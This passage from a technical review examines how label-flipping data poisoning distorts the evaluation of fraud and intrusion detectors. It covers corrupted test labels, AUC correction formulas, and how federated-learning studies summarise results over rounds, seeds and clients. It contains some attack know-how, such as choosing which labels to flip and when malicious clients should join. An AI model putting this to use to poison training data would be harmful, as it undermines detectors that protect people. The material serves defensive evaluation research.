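The metrics in the fraud example have so far used correct test labels. Developers often lack these because their training and test data come from the same source. Suppose an attacker flips some of the labels on 20,000 payments before a supplier delivers them, and the bank randomly sets aside half of the payments for testing. About half of the flipped labels will be in the test set. Collecting the test data later doesn't help if the same people label them. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, point out that clean data are often unavailable for this reason.

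Corrupting only the test labels while keeping the clean fraud model fixed isolates the measurement error. The model still catches 80 frauds and raises 40 false alarms, so any change in a metric is an error.

| Test labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | AUC-ROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 99.40% | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.727 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| 40% of frauds relabelled as legitimate | 99.16% | 0.400 | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
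| 1% of legitimate payments relabelled as fraud | 98.42% | 0.670 | 0.40 | 0.504 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

In the second row, 60 payments still have a fraud label, and on average the model flags 48 of them. Recall stays at 0.80 because the attacker chose which frauds to relabel at random. Precision falls because 32 correct detections now count as false alarms. The same flips in training data lower recall and tend to raise precision.

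In the last row, the attacker adds 99 legitimate transactions labelled as fraud to the 100 real frauds. The model correctly lets nearly all of the 99 pass, but each one it passes counts as a missed fraud, so measured recall is halved. The attack success rate appears to rise from 20% to 60%, although nobody has attacked the model.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give a formula for accuracy when each label has the same chance η of changing to any of the other c − 1 classes:

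measured error = true error × (1 − cη / (c − 1)) + η.

The formula also fits the intrusion study by Mohammadian and colleagues, whose accuracies already suggested that test labels had been flipped. With 20% malicious traffic and 40% of labels flipped, the formula predicts an accuracy for an undamaged model within 0.2 percentage points of the reported one.

### The formula for measured AUC

Let a be the share of false members among the cases labelled positive, and b the share among those labelled negative. Menon and colleagues prove that if the flips are random within each class,

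measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b) / 2.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, reach an equivalent result by sorting pairs of cases. Draw one case labelled fraud and one labelled legitimate:

- With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are right, and the first case scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC.
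- With probability ab, both labels are wrong, and this probability is one minus the true AUC.
- Otherwise both cases belong to the same true class, and the probability is one half.

Adding up these cases gives the formula. In the second row of the table, a is zero and b is 40 / 9,940, or 0.4%, so AUC hardly changes. In the last row, b is zero but a is 99 / 199, or 49.7%, and AUC drops to 0.700.

A small flip rate can therefore produce a very large value of a. If π is the true share of positives and the attacker flips negative labels at rate r₋, then a = (1 − π)r₋ / (observed share of positives). *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) gives a simpler formula for symmetric noise, measured AUC = (1 − 2p) × true AUC + p, which corresponds to a = b = p. In the fraud example, using the 1% flip rate as p would give an expected measured AUC of 0.890, but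 the actual value would be about 0.70 because flipping 1% of all labels makes half of the labelled frauds false.

Balanced error and balanced accuracy follow the same formula. Both rank models correctly as long as a + b is below 1, but the differences between the models' scores shrink to 1 − a − b times their true size. The attack that relabels every training fraud in group B lowers true AUC from 0.898 to 0.421. On the test labels in the last row, AUC would drop from 0.700 to 0.460, about half as much.

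Comparisons between models are also more precise when they use the same test labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for language models that write code, compared label errors shared by two models with errors drawn separately for each. For one task, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores was 0.57 with shared errors and 1.52 with separate ones. Shared errors largely cancel out if they don't favour one model.

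### When the test labels contain the attacker's pattern

Label flips that follow a pattern favour one of the models. Suppose the attacker relabels all frauds in group B as legitimate before the data are split. The poisoned model learns to classify cases in group B as legitimate, which matches their test labels.

| Metric | Clean model, correct labels | Poisoned model, correct labels | Clean model, poisoned labels | Poisoned model, poisoned labels |
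|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 99.40% | 99.24% | 98.92% | 99.72% |
| Precision | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.267 | 0.800 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| F1 | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.372 | 0.696 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.898 | 0.660 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.898 | 0.421 | 0.806 | 0.809 |

On the poisoned labels, the poisoned model has the same recall as the clean model and scores better on every other metric. The AUC formula doesn't apply because the label flips depend on the features that determine the scores. With a = 0 and b = 48 / 9,948, the formula would give the clean model an AUC of 0.896 instead of 0.806.

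When Chang and colleagues tested attacks that choose which labels to flip, accuracy on clean test data fell as the poisoning rate rose, but accuracy on the poisoned training data stayed almost constant, or even increased on a difficult dataset. Random noise lowered both accuracies at similar rates, so a developer without clean data would have seen that something was wrong.

Errors in test labels can favour a model even when there is no attacker. Santilli and colleagues studied scores meant to show when a language model's answer is wrong. Automatic graders labelled the answers right or wrong, and both the scores and some of the graders depended on answer length. With graders based on word overlap, using an answer's length as the score was competitive with methods designed for the task. With a language model as the grader, which agreed better with human judgments, answer length came last.

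*False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae in 76 images against expert labels and then against labels made by a related model. The two models had been trained partly on the same data and shared some errors, so the related model's labels made the results look better. Those labels also changed whether a difference in a fairness test was statistically significant.

Systematic errors in test labels may raise the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. On the mislabelled test images, larger models tended to agree more with the original labels and less with the corrected ones. Correcting the errors didn't change the overall ranking of models,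 but on ImageNet it would have put a small network above a larger one if the share of mislabelled images had been six percentage points higher.

Label errors in test data matter more as models improve. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, in an audit of a difficult image benchmark, 42% to 48% of the apparent mistakes by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

### Choosing models, thresholds and stopping times

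Developers also use held-out data, called validation data, to make decisions during development. If those labels are poisoned, the decisions can do further damage.

Suppose the attacker relabels a random 40% of frauds as legitimate in both the training and the validation data. The clean model has a measured accuracy of 99.16%. The poisoned model flags nothing but scores 99.40%, because its only measured errors are the 60 frauds that are still labelled as fraud. A developer who chooses by accuracy would pick the poisoned model. Balanced accuracy is still higher for the clean model (0.896 against 0.500), and so is F1 (0.533 against 0).

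*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that accuracy on noisy validation data is reliable for choosing models, but the proof does not apply to the fraud example because it assumes that a perfect classifier exists. No model can be perfect when group A contains both frauds and legitimate payments with the same features. The example does meet the proof's two assumptions about noise: flips are random within each class, and every class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one.

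Their guarantee is also too loose for a rare class. With 1,000 validation cases, it ensures with 99% confidence that accuracy on the noisy distribution is at most 4.8 percentage points below the measured value, but missing every fraud would lower accuracy by only one point.

Neural networks often start to fit wrong labels late in training, so developers stop when validation accuracy no longer improves. Toner and Storkey examine this practice when the validation labels are also noisy. They prove that accuracy on noisy labels is guaranteed to identify the best model only if all wrong labels are equally likely and the noise doesn't change the most probable label for any case. In one example, 42% of labels were wrong in a fixed pattern, and choosing a decision tree's depth by its accuracy on those labels gave an accuracy on clean labels 18% below the best available.

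Neural networks did much better in their experiments. Across ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions, stopping training based on noisy data matched or beat stopping based on clean data in 93% of settings, allowing for variation between runs. The two methods gave different results once the noise changed the most probable label. In the fraud example, this happens at a flip rate of 17% for group B and 37.5% for group A, so experiments on common image datasets give little reason to expect similar results for rare classes.

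Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid using validation labels. They track how often the model's predictions on the training set change and stop training when these changes reach a minimum, which usually happens just before the model begins to fit many wrong labels. When frauds are only 1% of the data, though, most of the changes counted could come from the common class.

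An attacker may not need to touch the training data. If the attacker relabels only the 48 frauds in group B of the validation data, the model remains clean, but its measured F1 is 0.372 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.696 at 0.7, where it flags only group A. Balanced accuracy also slightly favours the higher threshold. A bank that used either metric to choose between these thresholds would reduce its true fraud recall from 0.80 to 0.32.

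### Hand-checked test sets

The most direct remedy is a small test set whose labels someone has checked independently. This is expensive when a class is rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample needs 10,000 payments to include about 100 frauds.

Comparing two models can take much less checking, because the bank needs to check only the payments that at least one of them flags. The clean fraud model and the one trained after 30 random flips flag 120 payments between them, and checking these would show that the first catches 80 frauds and the second 32. The ratio of these counts is the ratio of the models' recalls, so the bank doesn't need to know the total number of frauds. In practice, the bank could use a model from before the suspected attack in place of the clean one.

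Measuring recall also requires checking payments that the model lets pass. A random sample of 1,000 of the 9,880 payments the clean model passed would contain, on average, two of the 20 missed frauds. About one such sample in eight would contain none, and the bank would conclude that recall was perfect.

Human checkers also make mistakes. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked labelling professionals to inspect images in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The professionals caught 91.67% of flipped labels but also flagged 9.13% of clean examples across the attacks tested. At these rates, checkers of a fraud test set with 40 wrong labels would find about 37 of them and wrongly question about 909 correct ones. Changing every questioned label would introduce far more errors than the attack did, so a second person would have to review them.

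A sample can also miss errors that only become clear in context. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a review of every training document in a large collection of scanned pages, which found that 8.97% had wrong labels. The same researchers had earlier estimated 8.1% from a sample of 16,000 documents. They suggest that reviewers notice some errors only when they see many similar documents.

Software can help choose which labels to check, but it does this poorly when it relies on a model trained on the poisoned labels. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested whether each image's label agreed with those of similar images. This check found flipped labels with an AUC of only 0.546 when the poisoned model determined which images were similar, compared with 0.967 when they used a public image model that had not been trained on the labels.

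The bank should also keep its trusted set secret. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) assumes a worst case in which the attacker can see the set and optimises the attack against it. For unregularised models on two of the image collections, a larger trusted set led to higher test error, because the attack fitted the set less closely and generalised better.

### Correcting the metrics

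If a and b are known and the flips are random within each class, the tester can reverse the errors:

true AUC = (measured AUC − (a + b) / 2) / (1 − a − b),

true recall = ((1 − b) × measured recall − a × measured false positive rate) / (1 − a − b).

For the test set with 99 false frauds, these formulas recover the correct AUC of 0.898 and recall of 0.80. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the estimate of a. If the tester estimated a at 40% instead of 49.7%, the corrected AUC would be 0.834. An estimate of 60% would give an AUC just above 1, which is impossible.

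Estimating the flip rates precisely enough is difficult for a rare class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels without any clean ones. Early in training, one model's estimates on CIFAR-10 were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. That is very good for a general audit, but in the fraud data, if 1.5% of legitimate payments were wrongly labelled as fraud, about 60% of the payments labelled as fraud would be legitimate. On a related dataset with human labels, the method also found only 28% of errors between similar classes, compared with 54% of other errors. This would help an attacker who relabels trucks as cars.

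Sometimes the data don't determine the flip rate. After 40% of test frauds have been relabelled, 48% of the payments in group A are labelled as fraud. The same labels could arise if 60% of the group were frauds and the attacker had relabelled 20% of them, or if 48% were frauds and the attacker had relabelled none. If the attacker flipped only fraud labels, and did so at random, the clean model's true precision could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.83, but its recall would be 0.80 in every case. Checking the 120 flagged payments by hand would give the true precision.

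Collecting several labels for each case can also help. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which testers can work out unknown error rates from several unreliable annotators. Three informative annotators can be enough, but with two, the data must also contain groups with different shares of positives. These methods rely on agreement between annotators, which becomes misleading if one attacker controls several of them.

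Chang and colleagues instead predict a model's clean accuracy from statistical properties of the poisoned dataset, using a second model trained on other datasets with known attacks. Their predictions were typically off by 10 to 12 percentage points. Predictions with that much error can reveal a severe general attack, but not one that makes the model miss all fraud, because that lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points.

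The corrections that assume constant flip rates don't work when the attacker uses a payment's features to choose which labels to flip. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best achievable scores from corrupted labels, also excludes such arbitrary flips. If the attacker relabels every fraud in group B as legitimate, the labels look the same as if group B had never contained any fraud. The bank can discover the difference only by investigating some of group B's payments.

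## Averaging over training rounds, runs and clients

Federated training produces a new global model in every round, so each metric has a series of values instead of the single value from ordinary training's final model. To report one number, researchers have to pick one round or combine several, and this choice can decide whether an attack appears to have worked. The same problem arises when they repeat the training with different random seeds, or when each client tests the model on its own data.

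### Why the rounds differ

Under attack, the values vary partly because the server selects different clients each round. Suppose 50 clients share the training data of the fraud example evenly, so each holds 200 payments, two of them fraudulent. Five clients are malicious and relabel their frauds as legitimate. This is a within-class flip rate of 10%, too low to change any decision if one model learns exact probabilities from all the data at once. But the server selects only five clients at random each round, and together they hold ten frauds. If one of the five is malicious, 20% of that round's frauds have a wrong label, and if two are malicious, the share rises to 40%.

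The following table assumes, as an extreme case, that each global model learns exact probabilities from the current round's data and retains nothing from earlier rounds.

| Malicious clients selected | Share of rounds | Fraud recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 0.80 |
| One | 35% | 0.32 |
| Two or more | 7% | 0 |

Mean recall is 0.57, even though the same ten flips would do no harm in centralised training. A real global model retains much of what it learned earlier, so its recall would vary less.

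### Final, best, worst and mean values

Two simpler cases make the summaries easier to compare. In both, training lasts 200 rounds, and after each round the global model is either the clean fraud model or a failed one that flags nothing. In the first case, the model fails in the last 20 rounds. In the second, it fails in one round in five, at random.

| Summary over 200 rounds | Last 20 rounds fail | One round in five fails |
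|---|---:|---:|
| Final recall | 0 | 0.80 or 0 |
| Best recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Worst recall | 0 | 0 |
| Mean recall | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Mean accuracy | 99.36% | 99.32% |

The final value describes the model that users receive if training stops on schedule. In the first case, the bank gets a detector that catches no fraud, although mean recall is 0.72 and mean accuracy is only 0.04 percentage points below the clean value. In the second case, the bank has an 80% chance of getting the clean model and a 20% chance of getting the failed one. A study that reports only the final round of one run would show either no damage or complete failure.

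The best value is what a server could achieve if it tested every global model on reliable data and kept the best one. The worst value matters if devices use each new model as soon as it arrives, because some users will then depend on the worst one. The worst value also tends to be lower in longer experiments. If 1% of rounds fail at random, the chance of at least one failure is 18% in 20 rounds and 87% in 200.

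Mean recall over all rounds is the expected recall of a model taken from a random round. It is also the share of frauds that devices catch over the whole period if they always use the latest model and fraud is equally common throughout. *Personalized Federated Learning on Data with Dynamic Heterogeneity under Limited Storage*, a 2024 paper on clients whose data change over time, uses a mean over all rounds to measure performance across the whole process. This is sensible when people rely on the model during training, but less relevant to a bank that installs only the final model.

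### Mean F1 and pooled F1

Recall and accuracy have the same denominator in every round if the test set stays the same, so averaging their values gives the same result as calculating them from the summed counts. This isn't true of F1. For example, if one round in five fails and F1 is 0.727 in the healthy rounds and 0 in the failed ones, the mean is 0.58. But if the average round has 64 true positives, 32 false positives and 36 false negatives, F1 calculated from these counts is 128 / 196, or 0.65.

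Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, examined the same problem in cross-validation, where researchers split a dataset into parts called folds and test a model on each fold after training it on the others. In one example, a text classifier had to find 15 positive documents among 1,504. F1 was 58% when computed from the pooled counts, 69% as the mean over four folds, and 73% when computed from average precision and average recall.

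They then simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they knew. Only pooling the counts across folds gave almost no bias. The mean F1 over folds was too low because, when a fold has few positives, missing one lowers F1 by more than finding an extra one raises it. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) found the same downward bias on a dataset of facial expressions.

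The recommendation to pool folds doesn't automatically apply to training rounds. The folds together make up one dataset in which each case is tested once, while each federated round tests a new model on the same cases. Pooled F1 is appropriate for a bank that uses every round's model in turn, because it describes all the decisions over that period. Mean F1 is the expected score of one model drawn at random from the series.

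How the software handles failed rounds matters more than either choice. Forman and Scholz warn that some programs skip folds in which precision is undefined. If a program skips the failed rounds here, mean F1 is 0.727, which equals the clean value and hides the effect of the attack.

Unlike F1, which is pooled, AUC-ROC is safer to calculate for each round and then average. Forman and Scholz found a mean AUC of 92% over four folds, but only 80% when they merged the scores into one ranking, because the four models used different score scales. Models from different rounds can differ in the same way. This problem does not arise in the fraud example, where merging the scores of a clean model with those of one trained after 40 flips still gives an AUC of 0.898, because groups A and B stay above group C in both models.

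### Early and late poisoning

In the founding study of label flipping in federated learning, Tolpegin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST for 200 rounds, with five of 50 clients taking part in each round. By default, five of the 50 clients were malicious. They tested three pairs of source and target classes on each dataset and averaged their results over ten runs.

With more malicious clients, the attack could stop the model from recognising a class at all. When dogs were the source class and cats the target, recall for dogs fell from about 69% to 19.7% with 30% malicious clients and to zero with 40%. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs made up a tenth of the test set, so their lost recall alone should have lowered accuracy by about 6.9 points. Gains on other classes must have offset about three of those points, probably mostly because the model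 recognised more cats.

The attack's effect on source-class recall depended heavily on its timing. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall fell during those rounds and recovered quickly afterwards. The final models had roughly the same recall as models trained without an attack, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to reach it. When malicious clients joined only after round 75, recall fell and rose sharply from round to round, and in one CIFAR-10 experiment it ended about ten points lower than it did without an attack.

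Tolpegin and colleagues traced these swings to changes in the number of malicious clients from one round to the next. When a round had three or four more of them than the one before, average recall fell by as much as 40 to 60 points, and it rose by similar amounts when the number dropped by as much. Such jumps are rare under the default settings, since random selection puts three or more of the five malicious clients into the same round about once in 210 rounds. They become more likely when there are more malicious clients or when malicious clients are available more often than honest ones.

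The composition of the last round therefore had a strong effect on the delivered model. The following table gives final source-class recall.

| Source and target class | Malicious client in last round | None in last round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airplane to bird | 73.90% | 82.45% |
| Automobile to truck | 77.30% | 89.40% |
| Dog to cat | 57.50% | 73.10% |
| Trouser to dress | 84.32% | 96.25% |
| Coat to shirt | 51.50% | 89.60% |
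| Shirt to T-shirt | 49.80% | 73.15% |

With five malicious clients among 50, the last round includes at least one of them 42% of the time. The expected final recall for coats is then about 73.5%, far from both figures in the table. The damage depends largely on which clients are drawn in one late round, so a reader who saw only this average might wrongly conclude that the attack reliably causes a moderate drop in recall.

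These experiments included no rare class, because the ten classes in each dataset were the same size. Recovery could be slower for a rare class. In the fraud example, five honest clients hold only about ten frauds between them, so a round without malicious clients gives the model few examples for relearning fraud. If the clients hold different kinds of data, such a round might contain no frauds.

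### Averaging the last rounds

In another experiment, Tolpegin and colleagues varied how often malicious clients were available after round 75. They averaged recall over the last 125 rounds to remove the variation between rounds. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, greater availability led to larger losses in recall, over 20 points in some settings. Availability made little difference below 10% because there weren't enough malicious clients to fill the rounds.

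Averaging over rounds gives a much more stable estimate of the typical effect. If final recall for coats is 51.5% or 89.6%, depending on the last draw, its standard deviation is about 19 points. An average over three runs, the number in this experiment, still has a standard error of about 11 points, so a difference of 20 points between two settings could easily be chance. If all 125 rounds in each run varied independently in the same way, averaging over them as well would cut the standard error to about one point. Neighbouring rounds are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but still large.

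The average ignores the order of the rounds. Mean recall is 0.67 whether the fraud model fails in the first 20 of the 125 rounds and then recovers, or fails in the last 20, but the bank receives a working detector only in the first case. The average is therefore better for comparing two attack strategies, as in this experiment, than for estimating the harm to a user.

Many papers use a shorter window, and its length varies widely:

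- *AntiFLipper* averages accuracy and attack success rate over the last ten rounds, because single rounds fluctuate by several points when the clients' data differ strongly.
- *FedAdaVR* (2026), which concerns training where few clients take part, usually averages the last 10% of rounds. In one experiment this means 150 of 1,500.
- *FedZMG* (2026), a paper on faster federated training, uses the name "Final Accuracy" for an average over the last 100 rounds.

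In the 200-round fraud case, where the last 20 rounds fail, the first two rules give a recall of 0, but a 100-round window gives 0.64. A reader who took "final" literally would greatly overestimate the delivered detector's recall. A ten-round window can also miss failures. If one round in five fails at random, about one window in ten contains no failed round and gives a recall of 0.80.

The choice hardly matters when the series is flat. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured the attack success rate after each of 50 rounds. When all ten clients relabelled their circles as donuts, the rate passed 80% in round 7 and then stayed close to 98%, so the final value of 97.8% is a fair summary of the later rounds. A mean over all 50 rounds would lie between about 87% and 93%, because it includes the early rounds, when the rate was lower.

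They also tested FLTrust, a defence that compares clients' updates with one the server trains on a small clean dataset. With FLTrust, attack success passed 80% in round 9 instead of round 7. A mean over all rounds could make such a delay look like lasting protection.

*Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based defence, reports the final value, the best value and the mean of the last ten rounds. It includes the mean because a model's performance can fluctuate in ways that the other two values don't show. The three numbers would distinguish the failed ending in the fraud example from a healthy run, but not always the random failures. A reader would need the minimum or the full series to detect those.

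### Reporting the best round

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tested a server that keeps the global model with the lowest test error instead of the last one. They trained a network on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients changed each digit's label to nine minus its value. In the paper's own, stronger attack, they manipulated their updates directly. The server combined updates with Krum, a trimmed mean or the median of each parameter.

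| Defence and attack | Error, last round | Error, best round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median, no attack | 6% | 6% |
| Median, label flipping | 16% | 6% |
| Median, manipulated updates | 28% | 11% |
| Krum, manipulated updates | 75% | 69% |

Fang and colleagues describe keeping the best model as slightly more secure and stress that their own attack remains effective. Against the median, though, keeping the best model removes the whole effect of label flipping. The protection is also unreliable, because the error under the median was 32% by either method when the attacker knew the data and models of every client.

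All clients took part in every round, so the gap between the last and the best round can't come from the selection of clients. The paper reports averages over 50 trials and omits the variances, which it describes as very small.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing by test error favours this strategy. A server has no access to the test labels, and the lowest of many measured errors is partly due to luck. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) recommends using separate validation data to choose a model instead of automatically taking the one from the last round. But *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (2025) points out that a result from the best round doesn't show whether the model would be usable without validation data.

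The best round also depends on the metric. In the histopathology study, which involved no attack, validation AUC-ROC under ordinary federated averaging peaked at 0.918 in round 3, while the area under the precision-recall curve peaked at 0.845 in round 4. A paper that reported the best value of each metric would be combining results from two different models.

When one class is rare, choosing the most accurate model can mean choosing the one the attacker wants. In the earlier fraud example variant with a 20% threshold, the poisoned model is more accurate than the clean one (99.24% against 98.60%), although it misses more frauds. If the poisoned model appeared in just one of 200 rounds, a server that kept the most accurate model would deliver it.

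#### Attack impact as a difference between best rounds

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, build the best round into their main metric. They define attack impact as

attack impact = highest accuracy over all rounds without the attack − highest accuracy over all rounds with it.

By this definition, the attack impact is zero in both cases of failed rounds in the fraud example, because at least one round reaches the clean accuracy of 99.40%. In the variant with the 20% threshold, the impact would be −0.64 points, as if the attack had improved the detector.

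Shejwalkar and colleagues study a different kind of attack, untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. They ask whether training can still produce an accurate model. The highest accuracy reached in any round is a reasonable measure of this if the server can recognise and keep the best model. They conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice when millions of devices could take part and very few are compromised. One reason they give is that the server selects a small fraction of devices each round, so many rounds include no compromised devices.

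This also tends to make the metric understate the attack's impact, because the attacker probably had little effect on the best round. On FEMNIST, with 0.1% of clients compromised and no defence, the results section reports an impact of about 5 points for data poisoning, while the introduction reports a fall from 83.4% to 81.4%. Neither figure shows how accuracy changed between rounds.

The paper provides some evidence that doesn't depend on the best round. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, the strongest attacks on two defences did not affect accuracy, and accuracy under a third defence fell by less than 5%. This supports the paper's conclusion about untargeted attacks, but it doesn't rule out the loss of one rare class.

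### Averages over repeated runs

Researchers repeat training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the initial model, the division of data and the selection of clients. The mean over seeds can hide runs that fail completely, just as the mean over rounds can hide failed rounds. If nine of ten runs produce the clean fraud model and one produces a model that flags nothing, mean recall is 0.72. The mean over rounds is also 0.72 when the last 20 of 200 rounds fail, but here 90% of banks would get a working detector and 10% a useless one.

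The standard deviation in this case would be 0.25, which is far too large for runs that differ only slightly. That gives some warning, but a reader would need the individual results to see whether one run had failed or several had done moderately badly.

*AntiFLipper* compared defences on CIFAR-10 when 40% of clients swapped labels between pairs of classes. One defence, Multi-Krum, averages the client updates closest to the others. With moderately uneven data, its mean accuracy over three seeds was 60.8%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. With evenly mixed data, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

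The paper doesn't list the three uneven-data results separately, but two runs near 70% and one near 43% would produce these figures. The low run would be about as bad as having no defence, which gave 44.2%. The detection results fit this explanation, because Multi-Krum would average the reported 75% of malicious clients found if it caught all eight in two runs and only two in the third. The mean of 60.8% doesn't show that the defence may fail altogether in one run out of three, which someone choosing a defence would want to know.

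A small number of runs may also miss the failures. If an attack ruins 10% of runs, three seeds will include no failure 73% of the time, and ten seeds 35% of the time. A small standard deviation over three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a defence never fails. Averaging over the last rounds of each run doesn't solve this, because rounds in the same run share the same malicious clients and the same division of data.

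### Averages over clients

The global model can also perform very differently on different clients' data. Khan and colleagues found that few studies of defences report this variation. Suppose ten banks train a fraud detector together and each tests it on 1,000 of its own payments. One bank has 82 frauds, all of a kind that an attacker has taught the model to miss. The other nine banks have two frauds each, and the model finds them all. It raises no false alarms at any bank.

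| Summary | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bank with 82 frauds | 0 | 91.80% |
| Each of the other nine banks | 1.00 | 100% |
| Mean over banks | 0.90 | 99.18% |
| All payments pooled | 0.18 | 99.18% |

Suppose ten banks have equally large test sets, one containing 82 frauds and the other nine containing two each. If the model misses all 82 frauds at the first bank and catches the rest, mean recall over the banks is 0.90, but pooled recall is 0.18. Accuracy is the same whether averaged or pooled, because the test sets are equally large, and it hides the failure either way. Pooled recall can also hide an attack on a bank with few frauds. If the model missed only the two frauds at one of the other nine banks, pooled recall would be 0.98, although recall at that bank would be zero.

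*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, explains that pooled metrics describe performance on a random case, while equal-weight averages describe performance on a random group. In its example of two groups, one with 10 cases and the other with 90, weighting the groups equally gives higher accuracy than pooling (85.0% vs. 81.0%) but lower F1 (73.3% vs. 79.6%).

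Clients with few rare cases make the equal-weight average very noisy. A bank with two frauds can only have a recall of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemical compounds, found a similar problem in a test fold with two active compounds and one inactive one. A classifier that guesses at random has an average AUC of 0.5 on such a fold, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The original study weighted this fold equally with much larger ones.

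Some clients may have no rare cases. If 100 frauds are spread at random over 50 clients, about seven clients will have none, so their recall is undefined. Skipping these clients changes which clients the average represents, and counting their recall as zero lowers the average even though the model missed no frauds there.

The clients included in the average can also change between rounds. *FedReady* (2026), a system for setting up federated training between hospitals, plots unweighted means over the clients whose results are available. It cautions that these curves don't represent performance over all patients pooled. For a proper comparison, it recommends reporting the patient-weighted score, the client mean and the number of clients that contributed in each round. Otherwise, recall could seem to recover from an attack only because the worst-affected client stopped reporting.

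### Recent studies of intrusion detection

Federated intrusion detection is a natural setting for these problems because some kinds of attack traffic are rare and organisations see different kinds. In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) trained detectors with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. Training on the network data lasted 100 rounds. Malicious clients joined after a safe period of 5, 10 or 15 rounds and relabelled source-class examples as the target class.

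*GShield* gives one value of source-class recall and one of F1 for each setting, without a spread over runs. Its definitions of the two metrics don't specify a round or an averaging window. These missing details may not matter much for a severe attack. On one dataset, with 25% malicious clients and a safe period of five rounds, source-class recall was below 0.3% under all four existing defences, while F1 was between 0.70 and 0.72. With *GShield*'s own defence, recall was 76.8% and F1 was 0.88.

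The results for weaker attacks are harder to interpret. On the same dataset, with a safe period of five rounds, raising the share of malicious clients from 5% to 10% increased source-class recall under all five defences. Under the trimmed mean, recall rose from 14.6% to 76.0%. Recall also rose under every defence when the safe period was ten rounds, so an unlucky final round is probably not the whole explanation.

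The clients held uneven mixtures of classes, and the two or three malicious clients in the weaker attack may have held an unusually large share of the source class. Repeating the experiment with different malicious clients would test this, and so would reporting the within-class flip rate for each setting.

The method in *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) does not produce a series of global models, so there are no rounds to average over. Each of three clients trains a random forest of 100 trees, and the server combines all the trees into one forest that decides by majority vote. When one client reversed 60% of its labels, the combined forest's accuracy was 99.96%, the same as without an attack. The accuracy of the malicious client's own forest fell to 84.33% on the same test set.

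If the two honest forests kept an accuracy of about 99.9%, the mean over the three clients would be about 94.7%, which matches neither the accuracy of the combined detector nor that of any single forest. Muallem and colleagues attribute the combined forest's stability to the 200 honest trees, which outvote the 100 poisoned ones. They expect more damage when a server averages model parameters, and they plan to test this. They also plan to repeat the experiment with several seeds, since the published results come from a single run.

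## What a poisoning experiment should report

Several results discussed so far are hard to interpret because one or two numbers are missing. Dahme doesn't give the clean network's recall for trucks, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* doesn't give the class mix of its test rows, and *GShield* doesn't specify which rounds its recall comes from. Each would take one line to report. The protocol below lists such items in the order they come up in an experiment, with the reason for each.

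### Before training

A study should first state the attacker's goal and access. Getting frauds past the detector and making it fail on everything are different goals that need different measures of success. For label flipping, the main detail about access is which labels the attacker can change. If these include validation or test labels, the flips can also distort model selection or the measured results. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists an inappropriate threat model among ten common pitfalls and reports finding it, at least partly, in more than half of the 30 security papers reviewed.

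The study should also name the source and target classes and explain how the attacker picks the examples. Flips out of the fraud class lower recall, while flips into it mainly lower precision. The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In the fraud example, it takes 40 random flips to reduce recall to zero, but only 20 if the attacker chooses them.

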